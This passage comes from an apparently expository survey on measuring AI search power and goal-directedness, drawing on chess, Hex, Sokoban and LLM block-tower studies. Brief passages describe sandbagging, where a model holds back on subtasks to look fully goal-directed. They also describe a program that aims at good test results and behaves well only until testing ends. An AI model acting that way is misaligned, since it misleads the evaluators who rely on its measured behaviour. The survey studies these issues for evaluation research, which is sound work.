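All of these measures are harder to apply when the search finishes before anyone runs the artifact. Direct optimization compares options when a problem arrives, as the Sampler and the Swapper do. Amortised optimization learns from many solved problems and then goes straight from a new problem to an answer. The name comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over time. Here, the heavy computation of training is spread over many later uses that each need little computation. Many systems combine the two methods. For example, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero uses a trained network to suggest promising moves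 and a tree search to explore what would follow from them.

With more computing power, a direct optimizer can search further, while an amortised one gives its answer after a fixed amount of work and can improve only through more training. Some people therefore find amortised systems reassuring, since their behavior should stay close to what they learned. That depends on the trained network not containing a hidden direct optimizer.

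The Table is an extreme case of search in advance, since it examines no orderings at all when it runs. Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, explain why a count of zero is misleading here. They define the difficulty of a problem as the smallest possible value of

length of the program in bits + log₂ (running time of the program)

over all programs that solve the problem and prove their answer correct. Without the proof, a program that simply printed the answer would make almost any problem look easy. Leaving the proof aside, storing the best of 40,320 orderings takes about 15.3 bits of code. Finding it by trying them all takes about 40,320 steps, which also adds log₂ 40,320, or 15.3 bits. The same knowledge can sit in the code or come from a search, and a count of search steps registers it only in the second case.

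Some systems never try out options. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) separates two things that people call optimization. A selection process can try any option, see how good it is and try again, and only its final choice matters. The Sampler is a selection process. A controller acts in the world and can take only one path, so every step matters. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly several routes and keep the best one. It may hit its target by steering with a formula, without comparing any options.

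Demski considers selection much easier to measure than control, because the options and the ranking are explicit and anyone can compare the result with a random option. A controller's power depends on paths it did not take, so a tester has to decide what would have happened on them. The distinction is blurry, because the more resources each test takes, the fewer options a selection process can test and the more it has to rely on choosing well without testing.

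A chess program is a controller, because it has to play each real game well, but it may choose its moves by selecting among simulated games. This inner search can only be as good as its model of the world. If somebody gives the Sampler the wrong switching times, it will still select among 1,000 orderings just as well by its own model, but the factory will lose time. A score for the inner search wouldn't reflect this failure, so we also need to measure what an artifact achieves outside its own model.

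### Evidence from Hex and chess

Board games provided some of the earliest measurements of how far training can replace search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones measured strength in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Over the range where extra training helped, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points. A model with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two-thirds of their games.

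Two Samplers would produce nearly the same result. Suppose one player draws n random numbers, the other draws 2n, and the highest number wins. Each of the 3n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the second player wins two-thirds of the time. The odds of winning are proportional to the number of draws, so drawing ten times as many numbers adds 400 Elo points, slightly less than the Hex models gained. Jones treats the resemblance as a possible coincidence. Other researchers have since found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024).

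Jones then varied the amount of search during play on the 9×9 board, from 1 to 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search. For example, a model that searches 64 positions is about as strong as one that searches four but has had ten times the training. Anyone who measured power by counting positions would rate the first model about 15 times as powerful, although the two are evenly matched. Jones was surprised that so little extra training could replace so much search, because a search has to deal with only the current position, while training has to prepare for all of them.

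Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to play chess without tree search. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish spent up to 50 milliseconds on each of the 15.3 billion estimates. They trained networks to predict these estimates from the board alone. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization can't explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

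The table gives some results from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs.

| Player | Tree search for each move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | None | 1777 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | None | 2292 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | None | 2299 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 |

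Three of these players do no tree search, but their ratings differ by more than 500 points. The best of them is rated much closer to AlphaZero with 400 simulations than to AlphaZero's policy network, the part that proposes moves. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into such comparisons, since the programs were trained differently and receive different information about the game. But the rating differences are large enough to rule out using the number of search steps to measure strength.

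"Without search" is a slight exaggeration, because the 270-million-parameter network scores every legal move, usually about 30, and plays the one with the highest score. In a smaller experiment, a network that output a move directly solved 65.7% of puzzles, while one that scored each move solved 83.3%. Ruoss and colleagues think the second network did better mainly because it had more training examples.

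### Looking for search inside a network

A network that does no visible search may still look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this on the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In each puzzle, the winning line includes at least a move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up move.

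Jenner and colleagues ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board. They then copied the internal values for one square from the altered run into the original run, to see how much the choice of first move depended on that square. When they did this partway through the network for the square where the follow-up move would land, the average effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, no other square had an effect larger than the equivalent of a drop from 50% to about 37%. They also trained a simple probe, a small model that reads information from the network's internal values, to identify the follow-up move. It was correct 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

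This is good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles that favored it, and they followed only one line of play in each. Search in the full sense would require comparing several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used 609 puzzles to study alternative lines in the same network. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found weak traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh (counting both players' moves).

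A network can also find the right answer and then not use it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. Its strength rises from 609 Elo points after the first layer to 2268 after the last. But in 8,648 puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first in a middle layer and a different move first at the end, usually a quieter, safer one. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher for the correct move than for the one it played. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal values to counteract its preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This is another reason to treat an artifact's test score as a lower bound, since a small adjustment may be enough to bring out an ability that the test didn't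 show.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found internal plans in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. The agent learned by trial and error and has no built-in model of the game, but the researchers could use probes on its internal activations to predict which way it would later push the boxes. The plans changed when a route turned out to be blocked, and the researchers could steer the agent by altering them.

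These plans appeared during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra computing time. A tester who can't inspect an artifact's internals could therefore treat gains from extra time as a possible sign of hidden search. Bush and colleagues note that other mechanisms might produce similar behavior, so the gains aren't proof. Hidden search also has limits. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban network that fails on a 40×40 level because its plan fades beyond 10 to 15 squares.

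Language models give weaker evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if it internally represents a later word, and that representation causes it both to produce the word and to prepare for it. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" before it reaches "accountant". The paper notes that a probe that can predict a model's later words is not enough, because a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but doesn't need to plan.

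Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest always chose "a", while the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Switching off the largest model's internal features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an". But when the models wrote rhyming couplets, even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Earlier research had found more planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, including a representation of "rabbit" that shaped the whole line leading up to the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also distinguishes information that a probe can find from information that the model uses.

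### Thinking for longer

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more computation to work with. This is partly direct optimization, because a model can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. DeepSeek-R1 learned to correct itself mainly through reinforcement learning. The written steps are a poor record of the search, so counting them is a poor way to measure it. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers removed or replaced parts of the reasoning without harming the answer, and others in which meaningless filler helped.

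Extra thinking often improves the result, but not always. In PostTrainBench, higher reasoning effort helped one agent and hurt another. A tester who tries only one setting can't tell whether more computing power would help or hurt.

Equal scores can also hide different methods, as Cheng and Zhang's own experiment shows. They trained five versions of one small network to follow chains of statements such as "A is B" and say which of two candidates the chain leads to. The training chains had three to six links. One version wrote out its steps. Two others fed their internal state back into the network six times before answering, without writing any steps. On new chains of the same lengths, these two were nearly perfect, and the version that wrote out its steps was also highly accurate.

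On chains of seven to twelve links, the wordless versions did best and the one that wrote out its steps did worst. A test limited to short chains would have missed most of this difference. The version that wrote out its steps relied on a shortcut, choosing its first step partly by how many statements led into and out of each option. One of the wordless versions had learned a reusable procedure that spreads outwards from the starting point, which Cheng and Zhang traced to eight of the network's 20 components.

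### Curves instead of single scores

Two artifacts can also tie when given one amount of computation and differ widely when given another, so a tester should report a curve of performance against computation. Suppose the factory now has 20 jobs, which it can order in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. The table gives invented average scores, in bits of steering, for the Sampler and for a program called the Planner, both running on the same processor. The Planner takes time to analyze the list first, then uses the results to guide its search.

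| Time allowed | Sampler | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 bits | 2 bits |
| 32 seconds | 17 bits | 12 bits |
| 17 minutes | 22 bits | 22 bits |
| 9 hours | 27 bits | 32 bits |
| 12 days | 32 bits | 42 bits |

The Sampler and the Planner would score the same in a 17-minute test. The Sampler would be ten bits ahead in a one-second test, and the Planner would be ten bits ahead in a 12-day test. A ten-bit lead means hitting a target about a thousandth of the size. If the owner has a large data center, the last row matters most, even if no tester can afford to run that test.

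The curves also give the other measures of search power. The Sampler gains one bit per doubling of time, and the Planner gains two. Because the Sampler is a random search, comparing the times the two need to reach the same score gives the Planner's K. To reach 32 bits, the Planner needs 9 hours and the Sampler 12 days, a ratio of 32, so the Planner's K is 1.5. At 22 bits its K is 0. At 12 bits it needs 32 times as long as the Sampler, and its K is −1.5. A single value of K could therefore make the Planner look better than random search, worse or no different, depending on the score chosen.

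Testers can sometimes extend a curve to budgets larger than they can test. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a formula to part of Jones's data on search at play time and accurately predicted the rest. Jones's curves are S-shaped, though, so a straight line would overestimate the effect of more search if fitted to the steep middle part and underestimate it if fitted to the flat early part.

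A network that answers in a single pass can still have more than one point on its curve, because its owner can add a search around it. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, 400 simulations per move raised Leela's policy network by 566 Elo points and AlphaZero's by 693. The simulations also use a second network that estimates the chance of winning, so not all of the gain comes from searching. Still, a tester who scored only the policy network would greatly underestimate what its owner could do with it.

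## How can goal-directedness be measured, and is it separate from ability?

A system with a lot of search power may use very little of it, or may use it for something nobody asked for. Measures of goal-directedness are meant to detect this. There are two kinds, because people use the term in two ways. One kind measures how well the pursuit of a goal explains what a system does. The other measures how much of its ability a system uses for a goal it has been given.

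### Any behavior maximizes something

You can always find a goal that fits a system's behavior perfectly. Even a stone on a hillside fits the goal of staying where it is. A useful measure of goal-directedness therefore has to require more than the existence of a goal that fits the behavior.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a strong version of this claim, that every deterministic behavior is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and beliefs. The stone, for example, is perfectly rational if we suppose it believes that rolling an inch would defeat its goal. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such explanations are rarely if ever useful, but their framework can't yet rank explanations by quality.

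Kosoy's measure ranks them by penalizing complexity in the goal and the beliefs. Several other measures draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks this stance is justified when it helps us predict. It doesn't help with a falling stone, because a wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "turn on the heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room at the right temperature". The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is far easier to describe as wanting to win than as a list of weights.

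*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. A device reacts to its input by a fixed rule, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. The method calculates how probable the observed actions are under a mixture of possible devices and under a mixture of possible agents. Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, then gives the probability that the system is an agent. In the paper's test, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four balloons. The possible goals are the balloons, and the possible devices are rules that choose a move from the previous move and the type of square ahead. When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, its moves are about 940 times as probable under the agents as under the devices. When it runs in circles for 25 steps, its moves are more than a hundred million times as probable under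 the devices as under the agents.

The triviality problem doesn't arise in this test because "do exactly what the triangle did" is not on the list of goals. If a tester allowed every computable goal, long and contrived ones would get very little weight. But the result depends on the list. In one run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. It is more likely to be a device if the test assumes that agents never change goals, but far more likely to be an agent if the test assumes that they sometimes do. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective. The probability is also a poor measure of how well a system pursues its goal. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away got higher odds of being an agent, nearly 100,000 to 1, than one that went straight to its balloon, because the first triangle's balloon was harder to reach.

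Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy. The first picks a policy at random, and the second picks a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's score is the probability that the second method would produce it divided by the probability that the first would, so a policy that serves only contrived goals gets a low score. In practice, they train a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier gives 90% to the reward method, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. In small artificial environments, policies with higher scores could reach more places and stayed put less often. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on one random token per text, on ten, or on all of them, and a classifier that read the models' internal activations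 could tell these versions apart on a new dataset. This shows that a classifier can detect how a model was trained, but not that it can detect whether the model pursues a goal.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how much better a goal predicts a system's behavior than random guessing does. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse moves one way or the other, and has a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

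1. Choose a decision and a goal. Here the decision is which way to move, and the hypothesis is that the mouse is after the cheese.
2. For every level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behavior that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond the hypothesis. For a single decision, the answer has the same form as the Boltzmann optimizer described earlier. The probability of a move with utility u is proportional to e^(βu), where β says how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. A mouse with β = 0 moves at random.
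3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) has to equal 0.8, which gives β = ln 2, or about 0.69.
4. Average the logarithm of the probability that this model gave to each actual move, and subtract the same average for random guessing.

For the 80% mouse, this gives

MEG = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that wanders at random scores 0. One can read the score as the amount of evidence each trip provides. Ten trips by the 80% mouse provide about 1.9 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1 in favor of the cheese over random wandering.

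A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a large negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. Yudkowsky's measure would give the same mouse zero bits. MacDermott and colleagues defend their result by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they mention a simple fix, making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random. The unsigned score is still useful for judging an artifact, because a program that always delivers the worst possible schedule can tell good schedules from bad ones.

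MEG stays the same if you add a constant to the utility function or multiply it by any number except zero, because a different β makes up for the change. With β fixed at 1, a mouse that never misses the cheese would look more goal-directed if you doubled the utilities, since the predicted chance of its moves would rise from 88% to 98%. MEG is zero for any goal that the system can't influence, because all its actions then have the same expected utility and the goal doesn't help predict which one it takes.

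The maximum MEG depends on the number of options. On its own job list, the Table always prints the best of 40,320 orderings, so it gets the highest possible MEG for saving time, ln 40,320 or about 10.6 nats, which equals its 15.3 bits of steering. On many unrelated lists, its stored ordering has nothing to do with the switching times, so the best-fitting β is 0 and its MEG is also 0. A tester can therefore use MEG to tell the Table from a goal-directed scheduler, but only by varying the list.

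When nobody knows the goal, a tester can take the highest MEG over a whole class of utility functions. The triviality problem returns if the class includes utility functions over the system's own actions, because every deterministic system then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utilities over other variables, such as the state of the world after the system has acted. With a language model, for example, you would have to look at the effects of the text it prints, because measuring how goal-directed it is towards the text itself would tell you little.

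Testing for a long-term goal could mean waiting a long time for the consequences, but one of the paper's theorems implies that evidence of the goal should show up early. If a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its MEG for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its MEG for next week's, provided the tester allows every utility function over each state.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only on a small scale, in a 4-by-10 grid where an agent must get past a cliff while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its MEG fell towards zero. They then kept the agent optimal but enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction. MEG for the true goal fell because success by luck became easier, but it stayed high for the best-fitting goal, which they searched for with a small neural network.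 The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its path better than the real one.

Applying MEG to a large system would be difficult. The tester has to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of the system aren't enough, and the calculation may be too slow outside toy problems. The search for the best-fitting goal may also settle on a poor one, which makes the result a lower bound. A system can score low because nobody measured the variable its goal depends on. The score also depends on which situations come up, so two almost identical policies that differ in their first move may end up in different places and get completely different scores. A low MEG is therefore not evidence against goal-directedness.

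### How much of its ability a model uses

MEG falls when an agent makes more mistakes, whether it makes them out of carelessness or because it can't do any better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring performance relative to ability. The tester states the goal in the prompt, so there is no need to guess it from behavior and no triviality problem. The score is

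GD = (actual return − random return) / (full-capability return − random return)

where the return is the total reward a system collects. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and its towers average 18 cm. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm, and the model would reach 19 cm if it made full use of its abilities. Its score is (18 − 15) / (19 − 15) = 0.75. The 19 cm is not the height of the best possible tower but the best this model could manage. A clumsier model that could manage only 17 cm, and did, would score 1.

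Finding the full-capability return is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting a task into subtasks. In the tower task, a model can measure each block as often as it likes, but every reading has a random error of about 10%. They first asked each model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of choosing the two blocks that looked tallest, given errors of that size, and averaged the heights of the resulting towers.

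The other three tasks involve arranging blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model only has to name the arrangement. In another, it also has to build the towers, but 20% of its moves go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt the task. The last adds the noisy measurements.

In tests of eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, most did not use their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement, but when it also had to work out the arrangement, it did no better than the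 other models. Longer conversations didn't explain these drops.

A model can score high on goal-directedness without performing the task well. No model did the planning and building task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness scores on it because they built about as well as they had in the building subtask. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Prompts had some effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse, but encouragement did not close the gap between performance and ability.

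*GDM paper*, a short critique of the study, argues that the tests are already too easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash score over 95%, so the tests can't show whether a newer model is more goal-directed than they are. The method also works only for tasks that divide neatly into subtasks whose results predict the result of the whole task.

Another weakness is the assumption that models try harder on short subtasks than on long tasks. If a model is careless on both, its estimated ability drops and its score rises. In the tower example, if carelessness on the subtask lowers the full-capability estimate from 19 cm to 18 cm, the same 18 cm tower scores 1 instead of 0.75. *GDM paper* suggests that an unexpectedly low score could be a sign of sandbagging. That would work for a model that held back only on the full task, but a model that held back equally on the subtasks could look fully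 goal-directed.

No one seems to have published a rerun of the block tests on the much stronger models that have appeared since. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) covers newer models, but it instead measures how often their written plans in the board game Risk mention the final objective. Gemini's plans mentioned it in 58.5% of cases, Claude's in 3.1% and GPT-5.1's in 0.4%. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when the plan mentioned the objective, compared with 4.1 on other turns. But most of the plans that mentioned it were probably Gemini's, and Gemini mentioned the objective more often when it already held more territory, so the mentions may not have caused the gains. A model can also pursue an objective without writing it down.

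### Mistakes that make sense on the wrong map

An agent may also do badly because it is wrong about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for such errors in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) by combining behavioral tests with probes of a model's internal activations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids of 7×7 to 15×15 squares, shown to it in full as text.

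The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training data that keys are worth having in games. This distraction from the goal would not have shown up in a test without a key.

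Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe to predict what was in each square from the model's activations just before the model began to reason. The probe was correct about 70% of the time, and on average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. They treated the map decoded by the probe as the model's picture of the grid and calculated the best moves on it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from a poor picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

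This figure probably overstates how many mistakes the decoded map explains. On an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so some mistakes will be optimal on a wrong map by chance. On the grids with the most walls, where usually only one move is right, the figure falls to 37.4%. The decoded map also fits the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid does, since 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the map and about 87% on the grid.

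Another probe predicted the model's planned moves. After the model finished reasoning, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It rarely predicted a sequence of five moves correctly, and did so slightly more often before the reasoning than after. It is unclear whether the model uses the information these probes find. In the chess network described earlier, changing the internal values for a single square was enough to change the choice of move. In this model, interventions worked only when Arghal and colleagues changed all the layers at once.

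### Is there an objective fact to measure?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or food now but not tomorrow. You can always make a goal more specific by adding a condition, and the same behavior usually fits several versions.

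Other agents make goal-directedness even harder to measure. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. The causal diagrams behind MEG don't allow this circular dependence, and the game theory methods that do allow it quickly become too slow as the number of options grows.

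Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside a system solves the problem, because different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be after cheese without representing cheese. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and could not determine which task a network had learned by probing its raw weights. This is weak evidence that goals are unreadable in general, because the experiment tested only weights, and Arghal and colleagues did find the rough position of a goal in a model's activations.

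On this view, a score describes how well a system fits the model someone uses to describe it, and different descriptions can be equally good. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such scores may be useful in suitable settings if people state their assumptions, but they would prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents.

People who measure goal-directedness can accept most of this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a measure like MEG makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate goals. Speed is also relative, but people who agree on a frame of reference will measure the same speed. Likewise, testers who agree on the goal, the variables and the environment will all get 0.19 for the 80% mouse, even if they disagree about what it really wants.

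Experiments can also help decide how specific a goal is. If two goals predict the same behavior, a tester can look for a situation in which their predictions differ, for instance by swapping the cheese for another kind. In the cliff experiment, a narrower goal fitted the agent's path better than the goal the agent had been optimized for. A tester can even handle the two mice by keeping one mouse's behavior fixed and treating it as part of the environment, although the other mouse's score then applies only against that rival.

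*The Veto Variable* acknowledges that, under this reply, a high score shows only that the behavior fits some objective, not that this objective is the agent's. Goals that no available test can separate remain tied, which is a serious gap when the artifact may be dangerous. For example, a program that aims for short schedules and one that aims for good test results could behave identically until testing ends.

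### A weak system trying hard and a strong system barely trying

The two families can rank the same systems in opposite orders. For example, one mouse has a poor nose, which smells the right direction on 60% of trips, and it always follows its nose. It reaches the cheese on 60% of trips. Another mouse has a perfect nose but follows it on only 60% of trips, and picks one of the two directions at random on the rest. It reaches the cheese on 60% + 20% = 80% of trips.

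| | Poor nose, always follows it | Perfect nose, often ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the cheese | 60% | 80% |
| Would reach it with full effort | 60% | 100% |
| MEG | 0.02 nats | 0.19 nats |
| Capability-relative score | (60 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 1 | (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6 |

The mouse with the perfect nose has a MEG score almost ten times that of the mouse with the poor nose, because the cheese predicts its movements much better. The capability-relative score is higher for the mouse with the poor nose, which does everything it can.

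Some of this disagreement comes from what the tester can observe. The MEG figures in the table use the true position of the cheese. If the tester could record what each mouse smelled and use that instead, the MEG of the mouse with the poor nose would rise to the maximum of 0.69, because it always makes the best choice given its information. The other mouse would stay at 0.19, so both measures would rank the mouse with the poor nose first. This works only because the weakness is in the mouse's senses. If a mouse could smell perfectly well but couldn't work out a route, the tester would have no such signal to record, and MEG would still treat the mouse's lack of ability as a lack of goal-directedness.

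Goal-directedness in the capability-relative sense is therefore separate from ability, but what a system achieves depends on both. Rearranging the formula shows how:

gain over random = GD × gain at full capability

The mouse with the poor nose gains 1 × 10 = 10 percentage points, and the other gains 0.6 × 50 = 30. The second mouse achieves more with less effort, and at full effort it would gain another 20 points. A low effort score therefore doesn't show that a capable artifact is safe, because a different prompt may be enough to increase its effort.

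## When is the artifact a stronger optimizer than its builder?

Whether an artifact is a stronger optimizer than its builder can depend on the measure used. A language model that writes a good chess program has built something that will beat it at chess but can't do anything else. The program is the stronger optimizer when measured in bits of steering over chess games, but the language model is stronger under universal intelligence, which gives chess very little weight.

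### Inclusion

The strictest comparison requires no score. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about. An agent has at least as much power in a new situation if it can still bring about every lottery it could before.

Tarsney compares situations that one agent might be in, and this section adapts the idea to compare two systems. An artifact is at least as strong as its builder if it can bring about every distribution of outcomes that the builder can, and strictly stronger if it can also bring about some that the builder can't. Someone who could aim either system at a goal would then do at least as well with the artifact, whatever the goal.

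An artifact is seldom stronger than its builder for every goal. Suppose three firms are bidding for a contract, and each would normally have a one-in-three chance of winning. The builder can keep any one firm from winning, which leaves the others with 50% each. The artifact can raise any one firm's chance to 60%, which leaves the others with 20% each. The artifact is therefore better at helping a chosen firm win, but worse at keeping one from winning.

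| Goal | Builder's chance of success | Artifact's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one particular firm from winning | 100% | 80% |
| Make one particular firm win | 50% | 60% |

The builder can't get any firm to 60%, and the artifact can't push any firm below 20%, so inclusion doesn't rank them. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that if you know nothing about an agent's goals, no ranking of all possible situations predicts which of two it is more likely to choose. An agent that is easy to please mostly wants to avoid a few bad outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants to reach a few good ones.

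Tarsney also considers a looser test that lets you swap the names of the outcomes before comparing systems. A system that can give firm A a 90% chance then counts as at least as powerful as one that can give firm B a 60% chance. This doesn't help with the builder and the artifact above, because each treats all three firms alike. The test is also doubtful for safety, where it matters whether a system can crash a video game or a power grid.

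Inclusion also counts abilities that nobody wants. By this criterion, a chess program that always plays to win is not at least as strong as a beginner, because the beginner can lose on purpose.

Real software seldom passes even a rough version of the test. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four methods to have AI agents improve their own scaffolds, and compared the sixteen resulting agents with the originals. Every new agent solved some tasks that the original had failed in all eight attempts, but also failed all eight attempts at some tasks that the original had solved. On 97 banking tasks, one new agent had an average success rate of 32.6%, up from the original's 27.4%, but it lost ten tasks while gaining 13. Some of these losses are probably bad luck, since an agent with a one-in-eight chance of solving a task will fail eight times in a row about 34% of the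 time.

Inclusion is more useful when the artifact is extremely powerful. An artifact that could make any of the three firms win with certainty could also bring about every mixture of those results, so it would include the builder and almost anything else. Tarsney makes a similar point about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

### Weighted scores and Elo ratings

A weighted score can rank every pair. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power as roughly the average reward it could get by pursuing each of many possible goals as well as possible. The score depends on how likely each goal is. In the contract example, the artifact scores higher if fewer than a third of the goals are about stopping a firm, and the builder scores higher if more than a third are. Turner and colleagues point out that some choices of goals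 give the most power to an agent that has shut down, because those goals reward being shut down.

Head-to-head contests need no list of goals, only a way to decide who won. Elo ratings turn the results into one number per player. If one player's rating is d points above another's, its expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a 400-point lead, E = 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 10/11, or about 0.91.

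A single rating per player can't represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B in 80% of their games, B beats C in 80% of theirs, and C beats A in 80% of theirs. If every pair plays equally often, all three win half their games and get the same rating, so you would predict an even contest between any two of them. If C is the artifact and A is its builder, you couldn't tell from the ratings that the artifact usually beats its builder. The ratings also depend on who plays whom. If A plays mostly against B, its rating rises above the others' even though it plays no better than before.

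*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) uses the same kind of rating for coding agents that rewrite themselves. A language model reads the code of two agents and picks the one that looks better. The Bradley–Terry formula, which is Elo in different units, combines these choices into a strength for each agent. One comparison costs about 4 cents, while running an agent on 50 coding tasks costs about $6. But the agents never compete, so the rating measures only how good their code looks to the judge. Fu and colleagues therefore still test the most promising agents on real tasks.

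### What to hold equal

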